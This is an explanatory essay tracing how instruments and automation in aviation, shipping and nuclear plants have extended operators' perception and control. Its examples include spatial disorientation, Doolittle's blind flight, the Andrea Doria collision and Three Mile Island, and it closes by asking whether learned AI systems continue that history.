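# How automation has extended human perception and action in safety-critical systems, and whether AI is the next stage

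## Operators, control loops and the question about AI

Automation is the use of a machine to do part of the sensing, analysis, deciding or acting that a person did or could do. It has developed over about a century in aircraft, ships, nuclear plants, hospitals and road vehicles, alongside instruments that measure things people cannot sense. Together they have changed the work of operators (the pilots, ship's officers, reactor operators, clinicians and drivers who are at the controls or on watch). A pilot in the 1910s flew by sight, sound and feel, while an airline pilot in 2026 spends most of a flight setting targets for automatic equipment and checking that the aircraft meets them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering the same workplaces, and people disagree about whether it continues this history or breaks with it.

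The dispute matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Knight's 2002 survey, *Safety Critical Systems*, names medical care, commercial aircraft, nuclear power and weapons as the traditional examples. His test is the consequence of failure, so it also covers less obvious cases such as ambulance dispatch. On 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service moved the whole city to computer-aided dispatch in one step. The system broke down as calls mounted during the day, and Knight sees good reason to think that people died or were harmed because of the delays. *Safety Critical*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, uses a slightly narrower definition, under which the failure must be able to cause the harm directly, but an aircraft flying in cloud meets both definitions.

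### One loop: holding a heading

A pilot flying a light aircraft through cloud wants to go due west, a heading of 270 degrees, but the heading indicator reads 262. This dial contains a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that keeps its orientation while the aircraft turns around it.

The pilot first reads the dial (sensing), then works out that the aircraft is pointing 8 degrees too far left (interpretation). Next the pilot decides how to correct the error. The *Instrument Flying Handbook* (2012), a training manual from the US Federal Aviation Administration, limits the bank angle to the number of degrees the aircraft has to turn, and never more than the angle that produces a turn of 3 degrees a second. So the pilot chooses 8 degrees of right bank, moves the controls, and looks at the dial again. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop: a measured error leads to a correction, and a new measurement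 of the result leads to the next correction.

A few lines of mathematics show why the rule works. An aircraft with speed *V* and bank angle *φ* turns at a rate of (*g*/*V*) tan *φ*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the pilot keeps the bank equal to the remaining heading error *e*, easing it off as the error shrinks. For small angles, and ignoring the time the aircraft needs to roll, the error then obeys

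d*e*/d*t* = −(*g*/*V*) *e*

which means that it dies away exponentially, with a time constant of *V*/*g*. At 100 knots that is about 5 seconds. The 8-degree error falls to about 3 degrees after 5 seconds and to about 1 degree after 10. A pilot who rolls into a 30-degree bank instead will turn at more than 6 degrees a second and use up the whole error in little over a second, probably before the wings can come level again. The aircraft swings through 270 and out the other side, and the pilot has a new error to chase. The FAA calls this overcontrolling.

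Interpretation is sometimes harder than in this example, because a pilot has to know the aircraft to understand what an instrument shows. The handbook compares a small propeller aircraft and a jet whose attitude indicators, which show the nose and wings against an artificial horizon, display the same nose-up picture. The propeller aircraft is climbing at 500 feet a minute and the jet at 2,000.

The last step, sensing again, continues throughout the flight. Pilots make errors, instruments have errors, and an aircraft performs differently as the air and its load change, so no pilot can set an attitude once and expect the flight to stay as it was. Altitude and airspeed also drift, so pilots must attend to several loops at the same time. Student pilots tend to stare at the heading indicator all through a 90-degree turn and neglect the altitude, although they don't need to look at the heading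 indicator for about the first 25 seconds of the turn.

### Where an aid enters the loop

An instrument changes what the operator senses. Inside cloud, a pilot has no horizon or landmark to reveal an 8-degree heading error, but the heading indicator shows it. The pilot still interprets the reading, decides what to do and moves the controls. Some newer cockpit displays do part of the interpretation by drawing a line that shows what the heading will be in six seconds if the turn continues. But the control loop still includes the pilot, and the aircraft stays off course if the pilot does nothing.

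An autopilot closes the loop itself. In heading mode, it measures the error, computes a correction, moves the control surfaces and measures again. The pilot selects a heading of 270 degrees and watches for deviations. This process does not require intelligence. The rule in the FAA's handbook, with its limit on bank angle, would work as a crude heading-hold autopilot if it were implemented with a gyroscope and a motor.

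Warning and protection systems intervene only at a limit and otherwise leave the ordinary control loop alone, whether a person or a machine is running it. An alarm set to sound at 45 degrees of bank would stay silent throughout the correction described above. A warning prompts the operator to act, whereas a protection system acts directly. Knight describes the primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which is designed to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. Its designers had to meet a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to be shut down. Counting failures per demand rather than per hour suits equipment that rarely has to act.

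An aid's position in the control loop affects how its failure appears to the operator. A faulty heading indicator misleads a pilot who is actively flying and may notice that it conflicts with the other instruments. When an autopilot disconnects, a pilot who was not flying a moment earlier has to take over. A failed protection system can go unnoticed until the plant needs it, unless someone tests it first.

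### Written rules and learned behaviour

The heading rule is an example of rule-based automation. A designer writes each rule to specify what the machine should do for a given input, so an engineer who wants to know why the aircraft banked 8 degrees can find the rule that caused it. A rule may still be wrong, and thousands of rules may interact in ways nobody foresaw.

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Its designers choose a set of examples, a measure of success and a mathematical model with many adjustable values. A training procedure alters the values until the outputs score well on the examples, and the designers then test whether the system also performs well on cases it was not trained on. Pham (2025) emphasises this generalisation to unseen data and the absence of explicit instructions for the task in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning and its Role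 in Developing AI Systems*, a talk at a workshop of the UN's civil aviation agency. Training is useful where no one can write the rule, such as a short formula for what a runway looks like to a camera in haze.

Two aviation systems do the same job in these two ways. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously near, and its designers built the logic by working through encounter scenarios. In its successor, ACAS X, weighted risk models developed through machine learning have replaced that logic, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a 2024 plan for bringing AI into aircraft safely. ACAS X is something of a borderline case, though. Its developers computed the table of instructions by optimising over a probabilistic model of aircraft encounters, which is quite different from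 training an image recogniser on photographs, but no engineer wrote the individual entries by hand.

People also use "AI" more broadly than this. The FAA's definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, and a generous reading could include a heading-hold autopilot. On that reading, aircraft have used AI since before the First World War, and there is little point in asking whether it is the next stage of automation. The question is more useful if AI means learned systems.

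Learning matters to safety engineers because the usual methods of gathering safety evidence in aviation assume, as the FAA notes, that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. A system is hard to explain in this way when its behaviour was learned rather than specified by a designer. In a paper for a regulators' conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) holds that the behaviour of a machine-learning model cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. An inspector therefore has to examine the training data as well as the program. The FAA also wants separate methods for *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, and *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service.

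Written rules are not always easy to check. The Sizewell B protection system had more than 70,000 lines of software running on more than 650 microprocessors. In system tests it passed 48 per cent of the cases, and Knight reports that for many of the others the testers could not determine whether it had passed.

### From gyroscopes to AI agents

This account of the American steps between the two world wars follows Timothy Schultz, a historian and former Air Force pilot. In the interview *The Man in the Machine* (Schultz and Clark, 2020), he and JP Clark discuss how instruments and automatic controls changed what pilots do.

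| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1912 | The Sperry company links gyroscopic instruments to an aircraft's rudder and elevators, producing the first gyroscopic autopilot; Lawrence Sperry demonstrates it in Paris two years later |
| 1922 | Sperry tries out automatic steering on an oil tanker |
| 1926 | David Myers, a flight surgeon, and William Ocker, a pilot, use a spinning chair to show that disorientation in cloud is a normal bodily reaction |
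| 1929 | Jimmy Doolittle makes the first "blind" flight, on instruments |
| 1937 | George Holloman takes off, lets go of the controls, and the aircraft flies and lands without his touching them again |
| 1947 | A US Air Force C-54 crosses the Atlantic on autopilot, take-off and landing included |
| 1995 | The Boeing 777, with computers between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, enters airline service; Sizewell B starts generating with software in its protection system |
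| 2005 | Stanley, a driverless car from Stanford University that uses machine learning, wins a desert race |
| 2024 | The FAA publishes its plan for assuring the safety of AI in aircraft |
| 2026 | Companies use AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks of many steps, for office and software work; in aviation, EASA expects near-term uses of AI to be "incremental rather than dramatic" |

Most of these dates mark first demonstrations, and ordinary use often came much later. The last row combines two different kinds of AI use. AI agents are spreading through work in which a mistake usually wastes time or money, while the aviation uses on EASA's list, such as assisting aircrew and air traffic controllers and predicting maintenance needs, must meet the evidence standards of a safety-critical industry.

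### What "the next stage" can mean

Calling AI the next stage of this history may mean only that learned systems came into use after gyroscopic instruments, autopilots and computerised protection. Dates can establish that, provided everyone agrees whether to count the first demonstration, the first official approval or the start of routine use, but any new technology would meet the same description. The word "stage" also suggests an orderly progression, which dates alone don't establish. The history did not pass neatly from extended perception to extended action. Sperry's autopilot preceded Doolittle's blind flight by more than a decade, so machines were holding aircraft level before pilots had learned to fly by instruments alone.

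A second claim is that AI serves the same function as the earlier aids, extending what operators can perceive and do. EASA describes the applications at Level 1 of its AI scale as "enhancing human capabilities". The FAA takes a similar view, asking engineers to treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors problems unless AI introduces risks that other automation lacks. Testing the claim requires evidence about which steps of the control loop the system performs, whether operators detect or control more with it than without it, and how they perform when its output is wrong. Simulator experiments and hospital trials, unlike a chronology, can provide this evidence, though only for one task at a time. A result for a system that reads medical scans may not hold for one that steers a car.

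The most ambitious version of the idea that AI is the next stage places it on a path towards full autonomy, with the operator's role shrinking at each step. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace this path from steam-age machines under direct human command, through programmed machines in the mid-twentieth century and adaptive automation in the 1980s, to autonomous systems that derive their decisions from data. They also argue that people should keep ultimate authority over such systems. The historian David Mindell rejects the idea of linear progress towards autonomy.

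Regulators' scales can make the path look more settled than it is. EASA's scale runs from Level 0, where AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision, to Level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels classify systems and don't imply that a system at Level 1 will move to Level 2. Showing that there is a path would require evidence that the human share has fallen across many kinds of system over decades without drifting back, and a reason to expect it to keep falling all the way. A single feat is weak evidence, since airliners still carry pilots decades after a C-54 flew the Atlantic automatically in 1947.

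Liu and Xu define automation by its fixed rules, and autonomy as the ability of AI-driven systems to work without human intervention in particular contexts. These definitions combine whether a system has learned from data with how much of the control loop it has taken over, but one does not determine the other. The 1947 autopilot needed no training data to cross an ocean, and a learned system that marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray may leave every decision to the radiologist.

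## Instruments that replaced the pilot's senses

Extended perception is the use of an instrument to detect something that matters for control and that the operator's senses would miss or get wrong. Binoculars amplify a sense by letting a ship's officer see a buoy from farther away. A radiation meter gives a reactor operator a sense that people lack. A turn indicator, a gyroscopic dial whose needle moves when the aircraft turns, replaces a sense that misleads pilots in cloud.

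Instruments that replace a sense are the hardest of these to learn to use. An officer has no reason to doubt binoculars, and a reactor operator has no bodily sense of radiation that could conflict with the meter. But a pilot who loses sight of the horizon still has a strong impression of which way is up, and has to follow the instruments when they conflict with it. In the 1920s pilots called flight without an outside view "blind flying", and many died attempting it.

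### Why a pilot in cloud cannot feel a turn

The inner ear detects rotation with fluid-filled rings called semicircular canals. *Orientation and disorientation in aviation* (Stott, 2013) describes how they work. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind the canal wall and bends a gelatinous flap across the canal. Hair cells in the flap send the brain a signal that matches the rate of rotation. The signal is accurate for ordinary head movements, which are short. But in a long, steady turn, the flap slowly returns to its central position, and the sensation of turning dies away while the turn continues.

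Suppose the aircraft turns at a constant rate *ω* for a time *T*, and the sensation decays with a time constant *τ*. The pilot then feels a rotation of

*ω* e^(−*T*/*τ*)

When the turn stops, the fluid keeps moving and bends the flap the other way. That subtracts *ω* from whatever sensation is left, so the pilot feels

*ω* e^(−*T*/*τ*) − *ω*

which is negative: a turn in the opposite direction. In the 30-degree bank of the earlier heading example, *ω* is a little over 6 degrees a second. After two time constants the pilot feels less than 1 degree a second. On rolling level, the same pilot feels a turn of more than 5 degrees a second the other way, and anyone who "corrects" this feeling will bank back into the original turn.

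A pilot may also miss the start of the turn. On a laboratory turntable, people do not notice a brief rotation until it reaches about 2.5 degrees a second, and Stott expects the threshold to be much higher in flight, especially for a distracted pilot. A wing dropping at 2 degrees a second, below even the laboratory threshold, will reach 30 degrees of bank in 15 seconds.

It might seem that the pilot would at least feel the tilt. The forces in a turn rule this out. The lift from the wings acts at right angles to them, so it leans over with the aircraft. If the aircraft is to hold its height at a bank angle *φ*, the vertical part of the lift *L* must still equal the weight *W*:

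*L* cos *φ* = *W*, so *L* = *W*/cos *φ*

At 30 degrees of bank, the lift is 1.15 times the weight. Its horizontal part, about 0.58 times the weight, pulls the aircraft round the turn. The pilot follows the same turn, so the force from the seat tilts at the same angle as the aircraft and pushes straight up through the seat, as it does in level flight. A 70-kilogram pilot feels upright and about 11 kilograms heavier. At 10 degrees, the difference is only about 1 kilogram.

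Some early pilots hung a watch by its chain in the cockpit, hoping it would work as a plumb line. According to Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind*, the watch kept pointing at the floor throughout a banked turn.

Stott thinks writers on disorientation have blamed the inner ear too much. An accelerometer bolted to the aircraft would give the same false vertical as the pilot's body, because the force actually points through the floor. In one laboratory study, people without a working inner ear felt the same illusory tilt as everyone else. One pilot whose inner ears had stopped working after a course of antibiotics flew Royal Air Force transport aircraft for ten years before doctors discovered the loss.

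In a survey of British military accidents between 1983 and 2002, the pilots in 85 per cent of the disorientation cases had still not recognised the problem when the crash became inevitable. Reversed rotation is confusing enough to warn a trained pilot to look at the instruments, but a slow, smooth bank gives no such warning. Investigators often have to infer disorientation from circumstances such as the weather, so the percentage is less reliable than it looks, but it is high enough to suggest that the errors pilots don't notice are the more dangerous ones.

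The unnoticed bank then turns into a dive. At 30 degrees of bank, only 87 per cent of the lift acts upward, so unless the lift increases, the aircraft sinks, the nose drops and the speed builds up. The pilot notices the speed, assumes that the wings are level and pulls back on the controls. Because the wings are banked, this mostly tightens the turn. Pilots call the result a graveyard spiral.

### The rotating chair and the shoebox

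Many pilots of the First World War generation instead blamed the crashes on poor skill, and some believed that their instruments went wrong inside clouds. Doctors suspected defective inner ears. They tested the balance of would-be pilots and rejected those whose results fell outside set limits. Stott notes that the tests did not predict who would fly well.

William Ocker, the US Army pilot who later worked with the flight surgeon David Myers, had his own reason to doubt these explanations. In 1918 he was testing an early turn indicator in cloud. The needle showed a turn, but he felt that he was flying straight and level. Invention & Technology's *The Father Of Blind Flying* describes how he fell into a spiral dive and came out of the cloud with just enough height to recover.

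In 1926 Ocker went to Myers for a routine medical examination. In the usual eye test, a doctor spun the pilot in a chair and stopped it suddenly. Myers had added a demonstration in which he blindfolded the pilot first. *The Evolution of Instrument Flying in the U.S. Army* (McIntosh, 1988) reports that blindfolded pilots quickly lost track of which way they were turning and could not tell when the chair had stopped. Ocker did no better, and suspected a trick. He came back with a turn indicator and a small light inside a covered box, held the box to his face and watched the needle through a hole while Myers spun him again. *Blind Flying* (Dalitsch, 2015) reports that he then named the direction correctly every time.

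The demonstration had one main subject, and the chair reproduced only part of the problem. It turned about an upright axis, so it produced the fading and reversed sensations but not the leaning force of a banked turn. It was still good evidence against the usual explanations. Ocker, an experienced pilot, failed without the needle but succeeded in the same chair once he could see it. Other pilots who had passed their medicals also failed without it.

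Ocker and the Army pilot Carl Crane also threw blindfolded pigeons out of an aircraft to see whether animals that evolved to fly could do so without sight. The birds became disoriented, though most recovered or shook off their blindfolds. Stott adds that falconers' birds will not fly in a hood, and that London's pigeons stayed on the ground during the smogs of the early 1950s.

### Resistance from pilots and doctors

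In Schultz and Clark's interview, Schultz calls the 1926 finding a "paradigm change" because it attributed the fault to human physiology rather than to the individual pilot. According to Air University Press' review, *The Problem with Pilots*, his book compares such changes to the scientific revolutions described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in which many members of a profession resist the new view. Some pilots dismissed instruments as a crutch for the less talented, an idea that Schultz says took a few years to wear down.

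Besides pride, McIntosh points to small peacetime budgets, crude navigation equipment and the dominance of fighter aviation, which operated in clear weather anyway. The accident records did little to help Ocker's case. In 1921–22, Army investigators blamed the weather for 5 per cent of accidents, but for 55 per cent they either recorded the cause as unknown or held no investigation. The Army did not train its pilots to fly in cloud, so its investigators had no category for losing control there. Flight surgeons, in separate inquiries, blamed the weather three times as often as the aviators did.

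Doctors disagreed about what the inner ear contributed, although Schultz presents flight surgeons mainly as the pilots' allies, and Myers certainly was one. Isaac Jones, an Army flight surgeon whose work Ocker relied on, had a long rivalry with John Poppen of the Navy. Poppen held that flight in cloud required "complete dependence on reliable instruments". Jones and Ocker thought it important for pilots to understand their sense of balance as well, and in 1935 they looked beyond both instruments and balance to flight "by Robot". When Poppen attacked the phrase "blind flying" at a medical meeting in 1936, Jones and Ocker defended it, but by then neither side doubted that pilots needed the instruments.

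### Flying under the hood

Between 1929 and 1932 Ocker and Crane tested pilots in the air, with a canvas hood blocking the view outside. Fewer than 3 per cent of the pilots kept control for more than 20 minutes, even though the aircraft carried suitable instruments that gave them the information they needed. The exact percentage deserves some caution because the sentence that Dalitsch quotes from Ocker and Crane's 1932 book does not give the number of pilots.

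Jimmy Doolittle's flight of 24 September 1929 showed what a pilot could do with better instruments and a great deal of practice. His cockpit had two new gyroscopic displays, an artificial horizon (now called an attitude indicator) and a directional gyro (now called a heading indicator). It also had an altimeter, made by Paul Kollsman, that was up to twenty times as accurate as the standard type, which could be wrong by about 100 feet. Radio signals marked the line to the runway and his distance from it.

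Doolittle had already made more than a hundred hooded flights and landings with Ben Kelsey as safety pilot. On the morning of the 24th he found Mitchel Field in New York covered in fog and took off alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Blind* (1989) quotes his recollection that he came out of the fog at about 500 feet, circled and landed after ten minutes. He could presumably see once he was above the fog, so he did not fly blind the whole way.

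The official flight followed that day. A hood covered Doolittle's seat, and Kelsey sat in front with his hands in the air to show that he was not flying. Doolittle took off, flew a set course and landed in 15 minutes. To land, he glided at 60 miles an hour straight into the ground and let the undercarriage absorb the shock. He later called the approach and landing "sloppy".

The FAA's *Flying Blind* dates the first blind solo flight to May 1932, when Albert Hegenberger flew without a check pilot. Doolittle's flight proved that a pilot could fly from take-off to landing by instruments and radio, but he was an exceptional pilot with a doctorate in aeronautics and months of rehearsal, so it did not show how well an ordinary pilot would do.

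The US Army Air Corps' instrument course, introduced in 1930, gave pilots about ten hours of flying, and McIntosh describes it as little more than an introduction. When President Roosevelt cancelled the airlines' mail contracts in 1934, the Air Corps had ten days to prepare to fly the mail in all weather. By June it had suffered 66 accidents and 12 deaths, many of them in bad weather or darkness. The Air Corps doubled instrument training for student pilots before the operation ended.

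### The 180-degree turn experiment

In *180-Degree Turn Experiment*, a University of Illinois study, Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron (1954) looked for a simple procedure that would let a pilot with no instrument training turn round and fly back out of a cloud. Their 20 volunteers, aged 19 to 60, had never flown on instruments, even in simulated conditions.

The researchers also made the task difficult. They used a Beechcraft Bonanza, the light aircraft in which the procedure had been hardest in preliminary tests, and none of the volunteers had flown one solo. The researchers loaded it to its maximum weight, with the balance point as far back as the rules allowed, and covered the artificial horizon, the directional gyro and the rate-of-climb indicator. That left a turn indicator, an airspeed indicator, an altimeter and a magnetic compass. Amber windows and blue goggles together blocked the view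 outside.

On the first flight, each volunteer put on the goggles and tried to fly straight and level. The instructor stopped the attempt when the aircraft stalled, banked beyond 45 degrees, exceeded its normal fast cruising speed, or lost height or direction for a long time. Nineteen volunteers entered a graveyard spiral, and one pulled the nose up almost to a stall.

| Time from putting on the goggles to the instructor's intervention | |
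|---|---|
| Shortest | 20 seconds (two pilots) |
| Average | 178 seconds |
| Longest | 8 minutes |
| Pilots who lasted 65 seconds or less | 7 of 20 |
| Pilots who lasted 6 minutes or more | 4 of 20 |

These times run only until the aircraft was in a dangerous condition, but a crash could follow quickly. Instructors took over in the spirals at 185 miles an hour, and the aircraft reached 200, just below its limit of 202, before they had levelled it. A pilot who descended out of a cloud at that speed and pulled up sharply could break the aircraft. In an abrupt pull-up, the load as a multiple of the aircraft's weight is roughly the square of the ratio of its speed to its stalling speed. For the Bonanza, (200/65)² is about nine, and its structure could fail at 6.6.

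The volunteers then had four teaching sessions of about an hour each, roughly 40 minutes of it in the air. They learned a short checklist, which the instructor fixed to the panel:

1. Take both hands off the control wheel.
2. Lower the landing gear to slow the aircraft.
3. Reduce the power.
4. Move the trim control to a mark that makes the aircraft settle at 95 miles an hour.
5. Set the propeller and the power to marks that hold the height steady.

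Throughout these steps, the pilot used the rudder pedals to keep the turn needle centred. Once the aircraft was steady, the pilot noted the compass heading, turned gently back the way they had come and centred the needle again. The researchers considered "hands off" the most difficult step psychologically, and it was also the step that stopped pilots from pulling the aircraft into a tighter spiral.

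In the final test, each pilot flew the whole procedure three times. Fifty-nine of the 60 trials succeeded, meaning the pilot avoided a dangerous condition and finished within 30 degrees of the intended track. In the other trial, the pilot forgot to reset the propeller and power, and the aircraft descended slowly under control until the instructor spoke up about 100 feet above the ground. The pilots had spent an average of only two hours and three minutes wearing the goggles.

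The experiment had no untrained comparison group, and the same instructor taught and tested everyone. The first flight was also meant to convince the pilots that they could not fly on instruments. Some of the improvement must have come from getting used to the Bonanza. None of this could plausibly account for a change from 20 failures in 20 attempts to one failure in 60. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the pilots learned about instruments in general. The procedure relied on the aircraft's natural stability to control speed and height so that the pilot could concentrate on one needle, and Bryan and colleagues didn't regard it as instrument flying in the usual sense.

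### Trusting a display against the body

A pilot who understands the inner ear can still feel a turn that isn't happening. After manoeuvring in cloud, pilots often feel that one wing is low although the artificial horizon shows level flight. They call this "the leans", because they tend to tilt their bodies towards the false vertical. Training teaches them to follow the instrument and tolerate the discomfort, though the sensation remains. Stott says there is then seldom any danger.

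The instrument also has to get the pilot's attention. The aviation writer Wolfgang Langewiesche observed in 1943 that when an aircraft turns in clear weather the whole world slants and wheels, but in cloud "only a gauge sits there quietly". Charles Lindbergh twice had to bail out in bad weather while flying the mail in 1926, and concluded that he must believe the turn indicator absolutely. Over the Atlantic the next year, he twice began to fall into a spin and recovered both times by trusting it. Schultz reports that pilots of the period called this habit "instrument consciousness".

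### Seeing through an instrument and reading one

The philosopher Don Ihde, in *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), distinguishes two ways in which people perceive through a device. In an *embodiment* relation, a person sees through the device and hardly notices it, as with a pair of glasses. In a *hermeneutic* relation, the person reads the device and infers something about the world, as when someone indoors looks at a thermometer and understands that it is cold outside.

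The altimeter is a clear example of an instrument that the pilot has to read. It measures air pressure, and the pilot sees a number or a pointer, which looks nothing like the ground getting closer. The pilot also has to read the turn indicator. In the early 1930s, the Air Corps' method paired each control with one indication, such as the rudder with the turn needle, and pilots corrected the indications in rotation. Instructors warned students not to picture the aircraft's position, because the extra mental step slowed them down.

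At first, the artificial horizon seems to extend the pilot's sight rather than replace it. Doolittle compared it to cutting a porthole in the fog, and McIntosh considers flying by it essentially the same as flying in clear weather. A pilot can see that the aircraft is banking from the tilt of the line, without combining the readings of several needles.

The leans are a good test of the porthole comparison. They vanish the moment the pilot gets a clear view of the world outside, but can persist while the pilot is looking at an artificial horizon. If pilots saw through the instrument, it should cure the leans as a window does. Stott's account of vision suggests why it doesn't. People normally keep their balance using the edges of their visual field, and a small dial occupies only the centre. At the edges the pilot sees a cockpit that appears to stand still. Pilots therefore read the artificial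 horizon, though its resemblance to the real horizon makes it much quicker to read than a needle. Ihde's distinction works better here as a matter of degree.

The difference affects how errors appear. Dirty binoculars visibly degrade the view, but a jammed artificial horizon can clearly show level flight when the aircraft isn't level.

### Cross-checking the displays

Pilots had to learn to trust their instruments over their bodies without relying completely on any one instrument. If the artificial horizon shows level wings but the turn needle is off centre and the heading is changing, the two instruments that agree suggest that the aircraft is turning and the artificial horizon is faulty. Many light aircraft drive the artificial horizon by suction and the turn indicator by electricity, so that losing one power source doesn't disable both.

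The pilot's sense of balance cannot settle a disagreement between instruments. In a smooth turn it indicates level flight, so it will always match an artificial horizon that wrongly shows the same. Instruments that work on different principles are much less likely to fail at the same time.

Cross-checking also protects pilots from misreading instruments that are working properly. Bryan and colleagues describe an accident they call the "roller coaster", in which an untrained pilot stares at the airspeed indicator or the altimeter. The readings lag behind the aircraft's movements, so the pilot may see signs of a climb when the nose is already pointing down. Each correction comes too late and makes the next swing larger, until the aircraft breaks up.

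Even good instruments don't help a crew that isn't looking at them. Stott describes a helicopter approaching a North Sea oil platform on a dark night with fog nearby. Both pilots were looking outside for the green lights of the landing deck. They didn't notice the nose rise to 22 degrees because, according to the accelerometer recordings, the force in the cabin kept pointing at the floor. They thought they were high above the platform and about to overshoot it. The helicopter hit the sea about 300 metres short, slowly enough that everyone survived.

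## Navigation aids, radar and alarms

A pilot who trusted the artificial horizon could keep an aircraft level in cloud but could not tell where it was. Human senses cannot find a runway through ten miles of fog or judge how much oxygen is in another person's blood. Instruments for these jobs detect a signal, such as a radio wave or a beam of light, and derive a measurement from it. The measurement depends on assumptions, and when one of them fails, the display can be wrong but look normal.

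### From a signal to a position

In the late 1920s the United States began building radio ranges, beacons that marked airways with sound. Each beacon sent the Morse letter A (dot-dash) into two opposite quarters of the sky and the letter N (dash-dot) into the other two. The quarters met along four lines leading to the beacon. On these lines the dots and dashes filled each other's gaps, and the pilot heard a steady tone. The tone didn't give the distance to the beacon, and a pilot who heard only an A could be in either of two opposite quarters.

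The instrument landing system, which airports adopted from the 1940s, sends two overlapping beams along the runway's centreline, one carrying a 90-hertz tone and the other a 150-hertz tone. The receiver compares their strengths and moves a needle. If the tones are equally strong, the aircraft is on the centreline, and if the 90-hertz tone is stronger, the aircraft is to the left. Another pair of beams marks the descent path in the same way. The needle shows an angle, so the same deflection means a smaller distance off course as the aircraft nears the runway. An aircraft 1 degree off the centreline is about 160 metres to one side at 5 nautical miles, but only 16 metres at half a nautical mile.

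A marine radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. The pulse travels to the target and back at the speed of light *c*, so an echo after a time *t* gives a range of

*r* = *ct*/2

A radar echo that returns after 124 millionths of a second comes from an object 10 nautical miles away. The direction of the rotating aerial gives the object's bearing.

Satellite navigation also turns time into distance, but the signal goes only one way. Each satellite of the Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver measures the delay *t*ᵢ before the signal from satellite *i* arrives. The receiver's cheap clock is wrong by some amount *b*, so the distance *d*ᵢ to the satellite satisfies

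*ct*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + *cb*

A clock error of one millionth of a second would shift every measured distance by 300 metres. The receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error *b*, so it needs at least four satellites. With fewer, it must use another source of information or stop giving a position.

The *state of the world* is the actual condition of the ship, aircraft, plant or patient. The *displayed state* is what the instrument shows, and operators in cloud, in fog or behind a reactor's shielding have to act on it. Three well-documented accidents show different ways the displayed state can differ from the state of the world.

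### The Andrea Doria and the Stockholm

On the night of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner Andrea Doria was heading for New York through fog at 21.8 knots. According to Time's *The Italian Story*, a report of her captain's testimony, her radar first detected the Swedish liner Stockholm at 10.45 p.m., about 17 miles away. The Stockholm was coming the other way at 18 knots, so the ships were closing at nearly 40 knots and had about 25 minutes before they met. Each ship had the other on radar, but they collided and 51 people died.

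*SS Andrea Doria*, an article from the marine engineers' institute IMarEST, describes how the two ships' officers interpreted the encounter in opposite ways. The Stockholm's officer placed the Andrea Doria slightly to his left and prepared to pass left side to left side, while the Andrea Doria's officers placed the Stockholm slightly to their right and prepared to pass right side to right side. Radar sets of the time didn't show which way a target was moving. *Radar* (Pansmith, 1971), published in a US Coast Guard magazine, explains that the screen gives a bearing and a distance at one instant, so an officer has to plot several observations to see how the situation is developing.

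The geometry shows how delicate such a plot is. Suppose a ship on a steady course observes a target at range *r*₁ and later at range *r*₂, and the bearing changes by an angle *β* in between. If neither ship turns, the target will pass at a distance of

*r*₁*r*₂ sin *β* / *s*

where *s* is the distance between the two marks on the plot. With ranges of 10 and 6 miles and a change of 2 degrees, *s* is about 4 miles and the ships will pass about half a mile apart. If the bearing has not changed at all, the answer is zero and they will collide. An error of 2 degrees in one bearing, which a ship swinging slightly about its course could easily cause, is enough to turn one result into the other.

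The Andrea Doria's captain testified that his officers watched the Stockholm approach but did not plot her course. The Stockholm's officer did keep a plot. PBS reports a theory by the naval engineer John Carrothers that this officer thought his radar was on its 15-mile scale when it was on the 5-mile scale, so every target was three times closer than he believed. The theory is disputed, and the shipping lines settled out of court before any judge ruled on the cause. Their accounts conflicted even on the weather. Time's *In Disaster's Wake* gives the Swedish version, in which visibility was good. The safest conclusion is that at least one crew misinterpreted accurate radar echoes.

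The false picture then made the emergency worse, because each ship made a turn that made sense given what its crew already believed. According to Professional Mariner, the Stockholm's lookout saw lights just under two miles away, three minutes before the collision. The Stockholm turned right to widen a left-to-left passing, and the Andrea Doria turned hard left to widen a right-to-right one.

*Why is There This Urge to Pass 'Close To'?* (1999), an article in the Journal of Navigation, refers to the accident as a "so-called radar-assisted collision". The phrase implies that radar can help to cause the accidents it is meant to prevent, for instance by giving a captain the confidence to keep up speed in fog. A 1963 review in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes, Notebook and Progress* offers some support. Nearly half the ships in a group of collisions had kept full or nearly full speed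 until the collision or just before it. Some had made a series of small turns, known as "nibbling", which confused their own plots and those of the other ships. But a sample of only collisions can't show how often ships with radar sped through fog safely, or how many collisions radar prevented. Sieg (2018), in *Remembering the Andrea Doria*, reports that mandatory radar training became more systematic and widespread after 1956.

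### The light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and the reactor's cooling water escaped. The operators took a long time to realise this. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

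The light showed people in the control room only the command sent to the valve, so it would have looked the same whether or not the valve had responded. The feedback loop lacked a measuring step, which a sensor on the valve itself would have supplied.

The commission also found that the plant's owners had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. They had recognised that operators needed to know the valve's position, but the light only appeared to show it. Without the light, the operators would at least have known that they lacked this information.

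Other instruments showed signs of a leak, which BTW Media lists as unusually hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the reactor building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. No gauge showed how much water covered the reactor core, so the operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the relief valve. That level is normally a good guide, but with the valve open, steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank, and the level rose while the core was losing water. The operators thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling. The leak continued for more than two hours.

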